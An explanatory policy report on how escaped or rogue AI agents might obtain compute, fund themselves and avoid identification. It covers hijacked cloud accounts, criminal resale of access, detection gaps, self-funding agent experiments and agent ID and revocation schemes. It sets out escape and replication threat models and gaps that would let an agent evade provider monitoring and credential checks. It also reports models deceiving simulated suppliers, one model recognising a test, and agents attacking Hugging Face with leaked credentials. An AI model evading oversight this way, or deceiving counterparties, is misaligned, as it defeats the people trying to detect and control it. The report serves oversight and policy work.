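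Mostly the victims noticed the theft, often because of the charges. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* explains that the thief's calls looked to the provider like normal use of the account, so it charged the customer for them. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes cases in which charges approached $1 million before anyone discovered the theft. Many providers set no limit on usage and send bills periodically, so a customer without its own alerts may find out late. At $100,000 a day, a $1 million bill takes ten days to build up, while the thief with 500,000 calls made them in less than a working day.

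Providers' automatic limits can act before a victim does. In a May 2026 case investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, a thief sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before throttling slowed the account, according to Shivam in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*. Because throttling reacts to volume, it would also slow an honest customer with a sudden rush of work. Google also investigates abuse directly. It disabled accounts and other assets connected to several of the campaigns in its September threat report, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*.

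Cloud providers lose less from stolen usage than victims do. Unit 42 says victims have very little chance of recovering the money, which means the provider usually gets paid for the stolen usage. Providers still care about their reputation and angry customers, but they have less reason to find the fraud themselves than a bank would if it had to refund every fraudulent payment.

A thief can also avoid the developer's monitoring by running an open-weight model on the victim's machines. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects a China-linked espionage group of doing this in cloud environments it had already broken into. The group had earlier kept its access to some research networks for more than a year. Humans were in charge of this operation, but an agent that took over a company's cloud account could also run a model there.

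### A hijacked account, a paying account and a resold one

The thefts were discovered because somebody received an unexpected bill. Whether that would happen with an AI agent depends on how the agent gets its computing power.

| | Hijacked account | Paying account | Resold access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the provider | The account's owner | The agent | Often the victim of a theft |
| Who is likely to notice | The owner, from a bill or an alert | Nobody, unless a payment fails or an outsider complains | The victim whose key the reseller is using |
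| What they can do | Cut off the agent's access | The provider can close the account | Cancel that key, but not the reseller's others |
| Evidence from 2026 | Many thefts by people | No published case of a rogue agent | Outages at a criminal resale service |

If an agent ran on a hijacked account, the owner would eventually become suspicious, but perhaps not soon. Sixteen GPUs could hold a trillion-parameter model and would cost $768 a day at an assumed $2 an hour each. That is less than 1% of the daily charges in the worst thefts, and a large company might overlook it for a while. An alert for sudden large charges could miss it too, so the owner's best protection is an alert for new machines and newly activated services. Mandiant found that in several incidents the thieves had switched on AI services the victim had not been using.

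An agent that pays for its servers has no victim of this kind. The provider would see a customer who pays every bill and keeps the GPUs busy. Besides large file transfers, Air and colleagues list unusual GPU use, newly started model-serving software, and network scanning as signs of a self-replicating agent. On a rented GPU server, only the scanning would look unusual, and an agent that rents its next server does not need to scan for one to break into.

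Air and colleagues also cite a Mandiant figure of 10 days as the median time companies take to detect an intrusion. At 30 to 60 minutes per copy, an agent working without interruption could make 240 to 480 copies in that time, one after another, if it had machines to put them on. But the figure is for intrusions, where the attacked company can examine its own systems. It doesn't measure how long a provider would take to suspect a paying customer, or whether it ever would.

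A paying agent could still attract attention. If it used a stolen card, the cardholder would probably complain. If it attacked or defrauded people from its server, they could report the server's address to the provider, which might then close the account. Such complaints work well against an agent that causes trouble for others, but they would do almost nothing about one that earned its money honestly or committed its frauds from somewhere else. The identity check at sign-up may be the only check such an agent has to pass.

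Resold access is the most complicated case. Unit 42 describes a large grey market of "transfer stations", which sell access to leading models at a fraction of the normal price. Customers buy credits anonymously, and the service forwards their requests through a pool of real accounts, many of them stolen. One service charged about $60 a month for access that would normally cost $100 to $250. Techzine reports that another operation sold access at 40% to 60% below retail, and that the average price of an AI account on these markets doubled in 2026. Sysdig found a marketplace that took both PayPal and cryptocurrency.

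If an agent bought access this way, the victim of the theft could still notice and report it, but the report would not identify the agent. The victim would cancel the stolen key, and the reseller could move its customers to another, so the agent's access would only be interrupted. Google's researchers think this explains several outages that one resale service announced to its customers. An investigator looking at the stolen account would also find the requests of many unrelated people mixed together, as CrowdStrike apparently did in the May case.

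But the model's developer still receives every request that comes through a reseller. It can apply its misuse filters to those requests, and it might recognise the same agent across stolen accounts by the instructions in the agent's harness. The agent would also depend on a criminal business, and Unit 42 warns that such a business might supply a worse model than the agent paid for or read everything it sent.

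### Nobody is known to be looking for copies

No cloud provider is publicly known to look specifically for unauthorised copies of AI models, or to alert the models' developers to them. No provider appears to have published how much abuse its monitoring misses and how often it raises false alarms. Some may do these things privately, and they would have reason to keep the details from the people they are trying to catch, but their monitoring does not count as tested without published results.

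Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in AI, security and open-source intelligence for *Signals in the Noise*. They similarly conclude that the organisations able to see an escaped agent's traces, such as cloud providers, are not the ones monitoring for AI safety risks. They list 12 kinds of trace and rate an agent's replication across infrastructure as highly valuable to detect. In their view, outsiders would have little chance of seeing it, but a body with regulatory access to providers' data would have a good chance. They recommend formal arrangements for providers to share data with independent monitors.

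The most promising lead Bollinger and colleagues identify is traffic to the few companies that run the leading models, because an agent that relies on one of those models has to contact the company hosting it for every step of reasoning. That seems right for hosted models, but an agent with its own copy of an open-weight model makes no such calls, and they acknowledge that outsiders can see less as agents move to local machines. In June 2026 they also noted that nobody had tested their methods on a real loss of control, since none had been confirmed.

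Companies share information about human attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company shared intelligence about the operations it disrupted with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Unit 42 gave its findings on stolen AI access to the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members use such reports to protect their customers. Catching a stolen model would require the cloud provider to pass information to the developer, and the provider would first have to realise that it was hosting something the developer would want to know about.

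If a model's weights were stolen, the developer could tell cloud providers what to look for, such as a digital fingerprint of the files. A fingerprint would match only exact copies, and a provider could use it only where it could lawfully read a customer's storage. With an open-weight model, a match would not indicate a rogue deployment, because customers can legitimately hold the files. The provider would have to establish that no human was behind the account, which again depends on the identity check.

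Researchers could test fairly cheaply how well providers now detect rogue deployments. They could rent sixteen GPUs for a week, for about $5,400, and let an agent run an open-weight model on them, with the agreement of the provider's management but without telling its abuse team. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

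## Whether an agent could pay for its own operation

A cloud provider has little reason to investigate an agent that pays its bills and attacks nobody, so how long the agent lasts would depend on its income. Agents have earned very little so far. The best one makes about $1,250 a month in a simulated business, while the chips for one very large open-weight model rent for about $45,000 a month. A model small enough for a single gaming chip costs about $520 a month, which is less than that simulated income, so cost is a much weaker barrier for small models.

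### METR's forecast of 2024

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) makes the best-known argument that needing money would not stop rogue agents. In its scenario, a capable model gets out of its developer's control through theft, open release or self-exfiltration. Agents built on the model earn money, honestly or by fraud, and spend it on computing power to run more agents, which earn more money. METR thought the resulting population might reach thousands or even millions of "human-equivalents", roughly the number of people who could do the same work.

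METR considered whether agents could earn money through business email compromise, a scam in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and asks for a payment. It estimated that agents with 5% of that market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and it found no decisive barrier to growth on this scale. This finding is weaker than a prediction that agents would grow that much, because several obstacles could together stop an agent even if none is decisive alone.

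If the agents did earn $200 million, they could rent about 5,800 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year at November 2026 prices. That many chips can run more than 360 copies of a trillion-parameter model, each of which can serve many agents at once. Growth would depend heavily on their profit margin. Agents that earn 10% less than their chips cost could not keep all of those chips, while agents that earn 10% more each month and spend the surplus on more chips would double in number in a little over seven months.

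Some of METR's premises look stronger now that agents have copied themselves in experiments. Models that fit on one chip have also become much more capable.

Renting chips has not become easier. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median price for mainstream chips at $1.60 an hour in November 2026, up from $1.35 in October 2024. SemiAnalysis, which tracks the chip rental market, reports in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* that H100s without a long contract were sold out from February to April 2026. One-year H100 contract prices rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, according to its *The Great GPU Shortage*, and contracts of three months or more typically require a 25% prepayment. A new customer with no savings would have struggled to rent chips in that market. The premise that an agent could earn income has been tested most directly, because several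 companies have let agents try to run businesses.

### The monthly bill

A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter needs sixteen H100s. Sarı gives a median price of $3.92 per H100 per hour, so sixteen cost $62.72 an hour, or $45,158 for 30 days. Some sellers still offer H100s at $2 an hour, which would cut the total nearly in half, and a low-cost provider in the index charges a median of $1.79.

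| What the agent rents | Price per hour | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s at the median price | $62.72 | $45,158 |
| 16 H100s at the low-cost provider | $28.64 | $20,621 |
| 1 H100 at the median price | $3.92 | $2,822 |
| 1 RTX 5090 at the median price | $0.72 | $518 |

The RTX 5090 is a gaming chip with 32 gigabytes of memory. That is enough to hold a compressed model with 27 billion parameters, such as the Qwen3.6-27B that copied itself in Air and colleagues' experiment. An agent running on this chip would have to earn about $17 a day to pay for its own operation.

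Interruptible rentals of mainstream chips cost a little over half as much, but the provider can take the machine back at any time. The figures also exclude storage, networking and the agent's business expenses.

### Profit in a simulation

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests agents by having them run businesses. In its first simulation, an agent stocked and priced a vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) explained that the simulation also measured the ability to acquire capital, which many scenarios of dangerous AI require. The better models of early 2025 made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it forgot orders or misread delivery dates, and models rarely recovered from these mistakes. Average results hide these failed runs, and an agent that had to pay for its own operation might not be able to keep running after one.

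Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the benchmark, adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Each agent starts with $500 and trades for a simulated year. On the September leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, a profit of about $1,251 a month. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, ranked sixth, behind a model with $9,047, so it made less than $712 a month.

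An agent of this kind could not pay for sixteen H100s with one business. It would need 37 as profitable as GPT-6 Astra's, or at least 64 like GLM-5.2's. The chips could probably run that many, since the original simulation used more than 20 million tokens per run, and 20 million tokens spread over a real year is less than one per second. The agent would run out of customers long before it ran out of computing power. A single business with GLM-5.2's results might pay for an RTX 5090, but GLM-5.2 is far too large to fit on one.

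The simulated profits would be hard to repeat in real trading. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, which finished with $14,428, kept goods it had not paid for. A real supplier would stop delivering and might sue.

The simulation could also understate what an agent can do. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected that its suppliers and customers were fake, placed orders too small for wholesale prices, and came twelfth. Agents also have much room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 a year, four times GPT-6 Astra's result.

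### Losses in real shops

Agents have done best at selling snacks and novelties to office workers. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude agent running a small shop in the company's office lost money and let staff talk it into selling metal cubes below cost. With newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, the shop rarely had a losing week. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said in June 2026 that he did not think humans could do much better at vending (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

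The amounts are small, however. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts total sales from the company's seven machines at a little over $14,000 by August 2025, before subtracting the cost of the goods. Even if all of that had been profit, it would have paid for sixteen H100s for just over nine days.

Results got worse when Andon Labs moved on to ordinary shops. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a San Francisco store that rented for $7,500 a month. Luna had lost $62,000 after four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. A reporter who visited in September, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found $60,000 left, which would mean a loss of $40,000. One of these figures may come from confusing the money lost with the money remaining. Either way, rent explains a large part of the loss,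 and a rogue agent would have no reason to open a shop. The reporter also observed that revenue was far below the cost of the model's tokens, which is more relevant to whether an agent could pay for its own operation.

An agent running a Stockholm café had the same trouble. The café took in over $4,000 in its first fourteen days, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, including $952 from a customer who bought coffee to give away and $317 from a start-up that paid to have a pastry named after it. Such deals owe a lot to the café's novelty. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in May that sales since mid-April had reached only about $5,700, and that under $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, much of which had gone on setting up. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November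 the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the agent's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a newer experiment, is closer to what a rogue agent might try. Agents think up their own businesses and compete for real profit, and many of the businesses are websites selling small services. By early December, eight of these websites, including a translation service and one for printing funeral programmes, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. They may be only weeks old, and most human start-ups also lose money at first, but an agent that has to pay rent from its first month can't wait for a business to mature.

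| Business | Real or simulated | Result | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's vending machine | Simulated | $1,251 profit a month | The simulation and $500 in simulated money |
| GLM-5.2's vending machine | Simulated | Under $712 profit a month | The same |
| Anthropic's office shops | Real | Few loss-making weeks in the later phase | Purchases, deliveries, shelf-stacking, rescue from bad deals |
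| San Francisco store | Real | $40,000 to $62,000 lost in four to five months | Lease, money, payment cards, staff |
| Stockholm café | Real | Token costs at or above revenue on many days | Money, baristas |
| Eight online businesses | Real | $1,142 lost in total | The experiment itself |

Human help makes the real results look better than an agent would manage alone. Anthropic gave its shopkeeper no way to pay, so that a person would check every purchase, and it concluded that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support". When Andon Labs wrote its safety report, its staff could still read almost every customer conversation. Andon Labs formally employs Luna's workers, and one of the store's clerks told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store while the AI had a checklist.

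Some of this help, such as stacking shelves, would matter less to an agent working only online. Andon Labs' founders opened the store to find out what an agent can and cannot handle, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), and were not trying to maximise profit. These businesses are decent evidence that agents are still poor at ordinary commerce, but they provide little evidence about fraud, the basis of METR's large estimate.

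### Agents that are supposed to pay their own way

At least one public project aims to build an agent that funds itself. Automaton, an open-source agent by the developer Sigil Wen, is supposed to earn money, hold it in a cryptocurrency wallet and pay for the server it runs on. In the project's description, Wen promises an agent with no human operator and writes, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, Wen also announced it as an AI that replicates without a human.

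TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reported in February that thousands of these agents were running and using up $1,000 server credits within minutes as they competed to earn money. This is a good measure of how fast they spend, but it is not evidence that they can pay for their own operation, because credits are not income. The developer also buys the physical servers behind the service, so the agents still depend on a human-run business that can turn them off.

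*Surviving as an AI Agent*, published under the name of one such agent, Tiphis, describes the agent paying for its own computing for more than 230 hours, or about ten days. This is an anecdote, and the agent's income was not independently checked. The agent paid for a small virtual machine and for tokens, which is far cheaper than renting chips to run a large model but leaves it dependent on whoever hosts the model. Hobbyists have also reported agents making several hundred dollars in a week from digital products. That would cover renting an RTX 5090 for a month, but people rarely write about agents that earned nothing, and some buyers may have bought the products because an AI agent was selling them.

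### Where money passes an identity check

An agent that earns money also needs a way to receive and spend it. Banks in most countries must verify who is opening an account, and for a company they usually have to identify its owners as well. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard leave these checks to the bank that issues the card, which identifies the cardholder, and to the shop's payment company, which identifies the merchant. So an agent selling to the public by card would face an identity check before it could get paid, as well as when it rented a server.

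Regulated cryptocurrency exchanges have similar duties. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects them to identify customers and pass on details of the sender and recipient with each transfer. But no company opens a wallet whose owner holds the keys, so nobody checks the owner's identity.

| Route | Who checks identity | Who can freeze the money |
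|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | The bank | The bank, often on a court's order |
| Card payment | The card issuer and the merchant's payment company | Either company |
| Regulated crypto exchange | The exchange | The exchange |
| Stablecoin in a self-held wallet | Nobody | The issuer |
| Bitcoin in a self-held wallet | Nobody | Nobody, without the keys |

Automaton uses stablecoins, tokens whose value follows the dollar. Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at a given address, and a 2025 US law, the GENIUS Act, requires them to be able to obey orders to do so. An agent's funds can therefore still be frozen when it holds its own wallet, at least if investigators know the address. Most customers and many suppliers also prefer ordinary money, and exchanging between the two usually involves a company that checks identity.

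None of the business experiments tested these checks, because people had opened the accounts. Luna, for example, offered to send an employee an advance through the payment app Venmo but had no Venmo account. Banks may also find it harder to treat automated behaviour as suspicious. In September Andon Labs released Pion, a platform that gives agents access to email, telephone and banking so that people can hand a company over to them. If thousands of honest businesses let agents operate accounts that humans opened, a rogue agent using someone else's account will look much the same to a bank.

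### Competitors, banks and the cost of hiding

Competition seems the strongest reason to doubt that a rogue agent could pay for its operation through honest work. Anyone can download the same open-weight model and offer the same service openly. Their prices would tend to fall towards the cost of running the model, and the rogue agent has higher costs. Suppose competitors charge 10% more than the model costs to run, while the rogue agent pays 20% more for computing because it has to avoid careful sellers, and loses 15% of its income to frozen payments and closed accounts. On a job that costs a competitor $100 in computing and sells for $110, the rogue agent would spend $120 and keep $93.50. It could make up some of the difference by paying no wages or taxes, but its competitors may also have few employees.

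Fraud pays better than honest work because legitimate businesses don't compete for it. Human criminals do, and they have the same models as well as bank accounts and accomplices. The 5% share of the email fraud market in METR's scenario would have to come from these criminals or from new victims. The victim of a large fraud also has a strong reason to report it, and banks can sometimes stop the transfer or recover the money before the criminal moves it on. Nobody has published a test of how much of the stolen money an agent would keep.

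An agent needs savings to get through months when its income doesn't cover its expenses, because it can lose its server after one missed payment. But the more it saves, the more it loses if an issuer or a court freezes the balance. Spreading the money over many accounts reduces that risk but requires passing more identity checks.

All of these costs are a much greater burden for a large model than for a small one. An agent that needs $45,000 a month must find many customers or victims, which makes it conspicuous. One that needs $520 a month could cover its costs with a few successful frauds a year, and an agent that runs on stolen computing power needs no income to pay for chips.

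## Identifying AI agents online

An agent with an income still has to deal with companies that may want to know what it is and who is behind it. Agent identity schemes are meant to provide this information through a digital credential that the agent presents. A few schemes are in operation, but they depend on the agent or its operator wanting to be identified. Nobody seems to have published a test of one against an agent that tries to avoid identification.

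### What an agent ID contains

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an ID as a container for an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one agent working for one user. The attributes can include any useful information about that instance, such as which company runs it, what certificates it has, or what incidents it has caused.

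An AI agent's ID has to distinguish it from other agents running on the same model. If two customers run agents on one model and one of the agents starts sending scam emails, an email provider will want to block that agent without blocking the other. Neither the model's name nor a digital fingerprint of its weights can tell them apart. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls such a fingerprint a partial identifier because every agent built from the same release shares it.

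Several other measures are easy to confuse with agent IDs. Compute KYC identifies the customer who rents a server, not the software that runs on it. Proof of personhood shows that someone is a unique human, usually without naming them, and doesn't identify AI systems. A CAPTCHA is meant to detect non-human visitors but doesn't identify which agent is visiting. Watermarks and provenance labels mark AI-generated content, which can circulate long after the agent that made it has stopped running.

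### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a woman asks an agent to book her a hotel room for under $200. The company running the agent gives it a private key, which the agent keeps secret, and a matching public key. An issuer, perhaps her bank, confirms who she is and signs a credential that contains the agent's public key and authorizes the agent only to book hotels, for up to $200, until midnight on Friday.

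1. The agent presents the credential to the hotel's website and uses its private key to sign a random number that the site has just sent. A thief who had copied only the credential could not do this.
2. The site checks the issuer's signature, which would fail if anyone had altered the credential, and decides whether it trusts that issuer.
3. The site compares the booking with the limits. It accepts a room for $180 and refuses one for $240, even though the agent has proved its identity.
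4. The site checks with the issuer that the credential is still valid.
5. The site records the booking together with the credential's identifier.

If the agent books forty rooms by mistake, the hotel can use its log to find the issuer, and then find the customer through the issuer. Either of them can have the credential revoked, so that the fourth step fails the next time the agent presents it.

Chan and Kolt's team lists three attacks that an agent ID system has to withstand: altering an ID on its way to the service, forging one in the issuer's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Digital signatures protect well against the first two. The third is harder to prevent because someone who copies an agent's files may also copy its private key. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that hundreds of simultaneous instances could share one identity and present the same credential.

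Tying the credential to a particular machine is a partial remedy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that cloud platforms provide protected environments to which credentials are bound, so that stolen ones do not work elsewhere. It also recommends limiting credentials in scope and time and making them impossible for the agent to pass on. Under these rules, an agent could still copy itself to a new server, but the copy would not have a working credential.

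### From research papers to working systems

*Visibility into AI Agents* (January 2024) proposed agent identifiers, along with an "agent card" of further information. A year later, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) described how IDs could be combined with a system that links an agent to a person or company that can be held legally responsible, and another that certifies facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An ID could also connect an agent to any sub-agents it creates, which would help investigators trace copies.

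The same paper proposes separate channels for agent traffic. If a worm built on a language model were spreading, a service could close its agent channel and stay open to people. Most of these measures work only if many services take part. Websites now issue access tokens that are specific to each service, so an agent that misbehaves on ten sites can look like ten unrelated customers. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work across the internet.

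The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started with agents inside companies. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards could identify a company's agents, limit what they can do, link them to users and log their actions. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has released a summary of the responses, but in November its project page still gave the status as "Soliciting Comments" (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

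Booth and colleagues exclude "external agents from untrusted sources" from the first phase. That makes sense for a demonstration project, since a company can impose rules on its own agents, but it means the project will not initially address a rogue agent arriving from someone else's server.

Signed web requests are a more developed way to identify agents. Websites have mostly recognised automated visitors by the name they give, which anyone can imitate, or by their network address, which many customers of a cloud platform may use over time. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes an alternative known as Web Bot Auth. The agent's operator publishes public keys at a web address. Each request from the agent carries a signature, an expiry time and that address. The website fetches the keys, checks the signature, and stores the keys for later requests.

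OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent, and Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and Vercel can check signatures for the websites they serve, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth* (2026). The post gives April 2026 as the deadline for sending finished specifications to the leadership of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, were still revising their specification in September. They note that most web requests carry no signature, but there seems to be no public figure for how much agent traffic is signed.

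Payment networks have their own schemes for shopping agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a substitute for the customer's card number, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has the agent sign its requests so that a shop can distinguish it from a hostile bot. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal have completed "thousands of transactions" with agents, according to ITPro's *Your customers just gave a bot access to their wallet*, by an executive at a company that sells identity checks. That is a very small share of payments, since Visa alone handles hundreds of millions a day. The schemes rely on cards that banks have issued to people, so an agent without a cardholder would face a bank's identity check before it could seek an agent credential.

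### The Stop Rogue AI Act

House members Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, responded to the Hugging Face intrusion with a bill. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* dates its introduction to 15 September 2026, but the announcement from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), gives 9 September.

The bill would direct NIST to write standards that help organisations keep a continuous inventory of every agent on their systems and verify who built and operates each one, without relying on the vendor's word. The standards would also cover real-time monitoring and how to deny or revoke an agent's access at any time. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they would cover tamper-proof logs too, and that NIST would have a year to write them. The standards would be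 voluntary for most organisations, but contractors bidding for new federal contracts would have to meet them, according to 李's *Hugging Face安全事件成导火索，美国两党联手立法规范AI智能体*.

The bill's standards would be voluntary for most organisations, so Gottheimer overstated its reach when he said it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", as quoted in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. The bill mainly covers agents on an organisation's own network. It could help a company discover an agent running on a hijacked machine, because that agent would be missing from the inventory, but it would do much less about an agent that rents a server and visits other companies' websites.

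An inventory has limits even inside a company. OpenAI had launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so its inventory would have included them. The bill's provisions on monitoring and cutting off access are more relevant to that case.

Some of the bill's supporters could profit from it. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, has proposed a naming system for agents based on domains. Infoblox, which sells tools for managing domain names, praised the bill for favouring standards built on domain names. Palo Alto Networks, another supporter, sells security software. Their support is still some evidence that the standards are technically feasible.

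By early December neither chamber appeared to have passed the bill, and it will lapse in early January if Congress does not act. The draft AI AGENT Act is more demanding but at an earlier stage. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) circulated a summary of it in June. Under the draft, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would keep a registry of trusted agents, and agents would have to make clear to websites that they had valid authorisation.

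| Scheme | What it would establish | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs, as Chan and colleagues describe them | Which instance is acting, and facts about it | Research proposal |
| NIST's project | Which agents a company runs and what they may do | Concept paper; demonstration under consideration |
| Web Bot Auth | Which web address vouches for a request | In operation; standard still a draft |
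| Payment networks' schemes | That an approved agent is acting for a cardholder | In operation, on a small scale |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Which agents are on an organisation's network, and whose they are | Introduced in the House |
| Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act | That an agent is registered and authorised | Draft |

### Agents with no credential, or with someone else's

Meunier and Major write that their system "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at a certain web address signed the request. It doesn't show who runs the agent or whether the agent is harmless, and an operator can abandon one address and start again at another. A website learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature.

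An agent can also use a person's credentials. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, people routinely give agents their passwords, so consumer services struggle to tell an agent from its user. Some of OpenAI's agents used leaked user credentials in July. A website that receives a correct username and password usually treats the visitor as the account's owner, without asking for an agent credential. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

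A properly identified agent can also misbehave. *AI Identity* describes an agent that an attacker has taken over while its credential remains valid, its model's fingerprint matches and every cryptographic check succeeds. An agent that used its existing access to start a rogue deployment inside its developer's company would also pass these checks. Separate credentials for each agent would not prevent this, but they would at least let investigators see which agent did what. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same login.

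No published results show how any of these schemes performs against an agent that is trying to avoid identification. The programmers' tests that accompany Web Bot Auth check only that software computes signatures correctly. The closest real-world example is a lawsuit that Amazon filed against the AI company Perplexity in November 2025. According to the National Law Review, Amazon alleges that Perplexity's agent broke its rules on how automated visitors identify themselves. Amazon could sue because it knew which company was behind the agent, but it would have nobody to sue over a rogue agent.

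### Refusing unidentified agents

Voluntary schemes could still work if enough services turned away agents without credentials. An agent would then have to identify itself or lose access to much of what it needs. Web browsers applied similar pressure when they began warning users about sites without encryption, and most sites eventually adopted encryption.

But a website can only turn away an unidentified agent if it can detect that the visitor is an agent. Suppose that a site's daily visitors are 90,000 people, 10,000 honest agents and one rogue agent, and that its detection software recognises 90% of agents and mistakes 1% of people for agents. Without credentials, the software flags 9,000 honest agents, 900 people and probably the rogue agent. If 95% of the honest agents carried credentials that the site trusted, the software could skip them and would flag only 450 honest agents, along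 with the same 900 people.

Widespread adoption would make the search much easier by cutting the number of suspects from about 9,900 to 1,350. But two thirds of the remaining suspects would be people, and the site would have to ask them to prove that they are. As agents get better at imitating people, the site would have to question more of its human visitors, and it might eventually have to demand proof of identity or personhood from everyone.

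Both of Chan's teams see risks in identifying agents. The 2025 paper warns that reduced anonymity could expose people to harassment, discourage whistleblowers and make unusual opinions harder to express. If records of agents' activity leaked, attackers could use them to pick targets. A trusted intermediary could limit the harm by holding the user's identity and revealing it only for good reason, much as a licence plate identifies a car without displaying the driver's name. Meunier and Major recommend that signing keys represent a company or a role, not an individual. Either approach hides users' identities from the websites they visit, but someone still holds a record of who they are.

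Compulsory identification also gives power to whoever decides which agents to trust. A shop that can recognise a competitor's agent can refuse to serve it. Hobbyists and small start-ups may find it harder than Google to get onto an approved list. To address this, Senator Warner's draft would guarantee agents secure access to certain large platforms in exchange for registration and duties to protect users.

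Approval can be worth little if the approver is careless. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. A 2009 study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because untrustworthy sites had more reason to want one. A rogue agent would have a similar incentive to find a lax issuer.

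The 2024 paper recommends a milder approach, in which services that handle payments could limit how quickly an agent without an ID can act but should still let it in. This seems right for ordinary browsing, where a rogue agent gains little and the loss of anonymity would affect everyone. The case for refusing such agents is much stronger for opening a bank account, where people already have to identify themselves, and for renting a large number of GPUs, which relatively few people do. But in both cases most of the protection comes from the identity check on the customer, and an agent credential mainly adds a record of who authorised what.

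### Cancelling a credential

A company cancels an employee's access once, when they leave, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists many more occasions for revoking an agent's access, including the end of a task, a change of model, a leaked credential and an abnormal pattern of requests. It recommends four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. These let a company cut off an agent without deleting the records it would need to investigate what the agent did.

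Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. An operator whose key is stolen can remove it from the published list, but websites will accept the key until they next refresh their stored copy of the list. In Meunier and Major's example, a site may keep its copy for 24 hours, which is a long time for an automated attacker.

Another approach is to issue credentials that expire quickly. If they last five minutes, an issuer can cut off an agent by declining to renew its credential, and services will refuse the agent within five minutes. However, every agent has to renew 288 times a day, and all of them lose access if the issuer's system fails.

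Software companies are keen to sell faster ways to revoke AI agents' credentials. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that several, including Okta, Cloudflare and GoDaddy, argue for unique agent credentials and "machine-speed revocation". In a comment under a NIST blog post, the security company Atsign claims that its product can revoke access even to data an agent has already received, but the comment includes no test results. A system might be able to lock an encrypted file after delivery, but it is hard to see how it could take back a password that the agent had already copied elsewhere.

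Services also have to act on a cancellation after they receive it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) describes how a system can acknowledge an order to revoke an agent's access while jobs the agent started are still running. ITPro reports that in a survey by Kiteworks, which sells data security software, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

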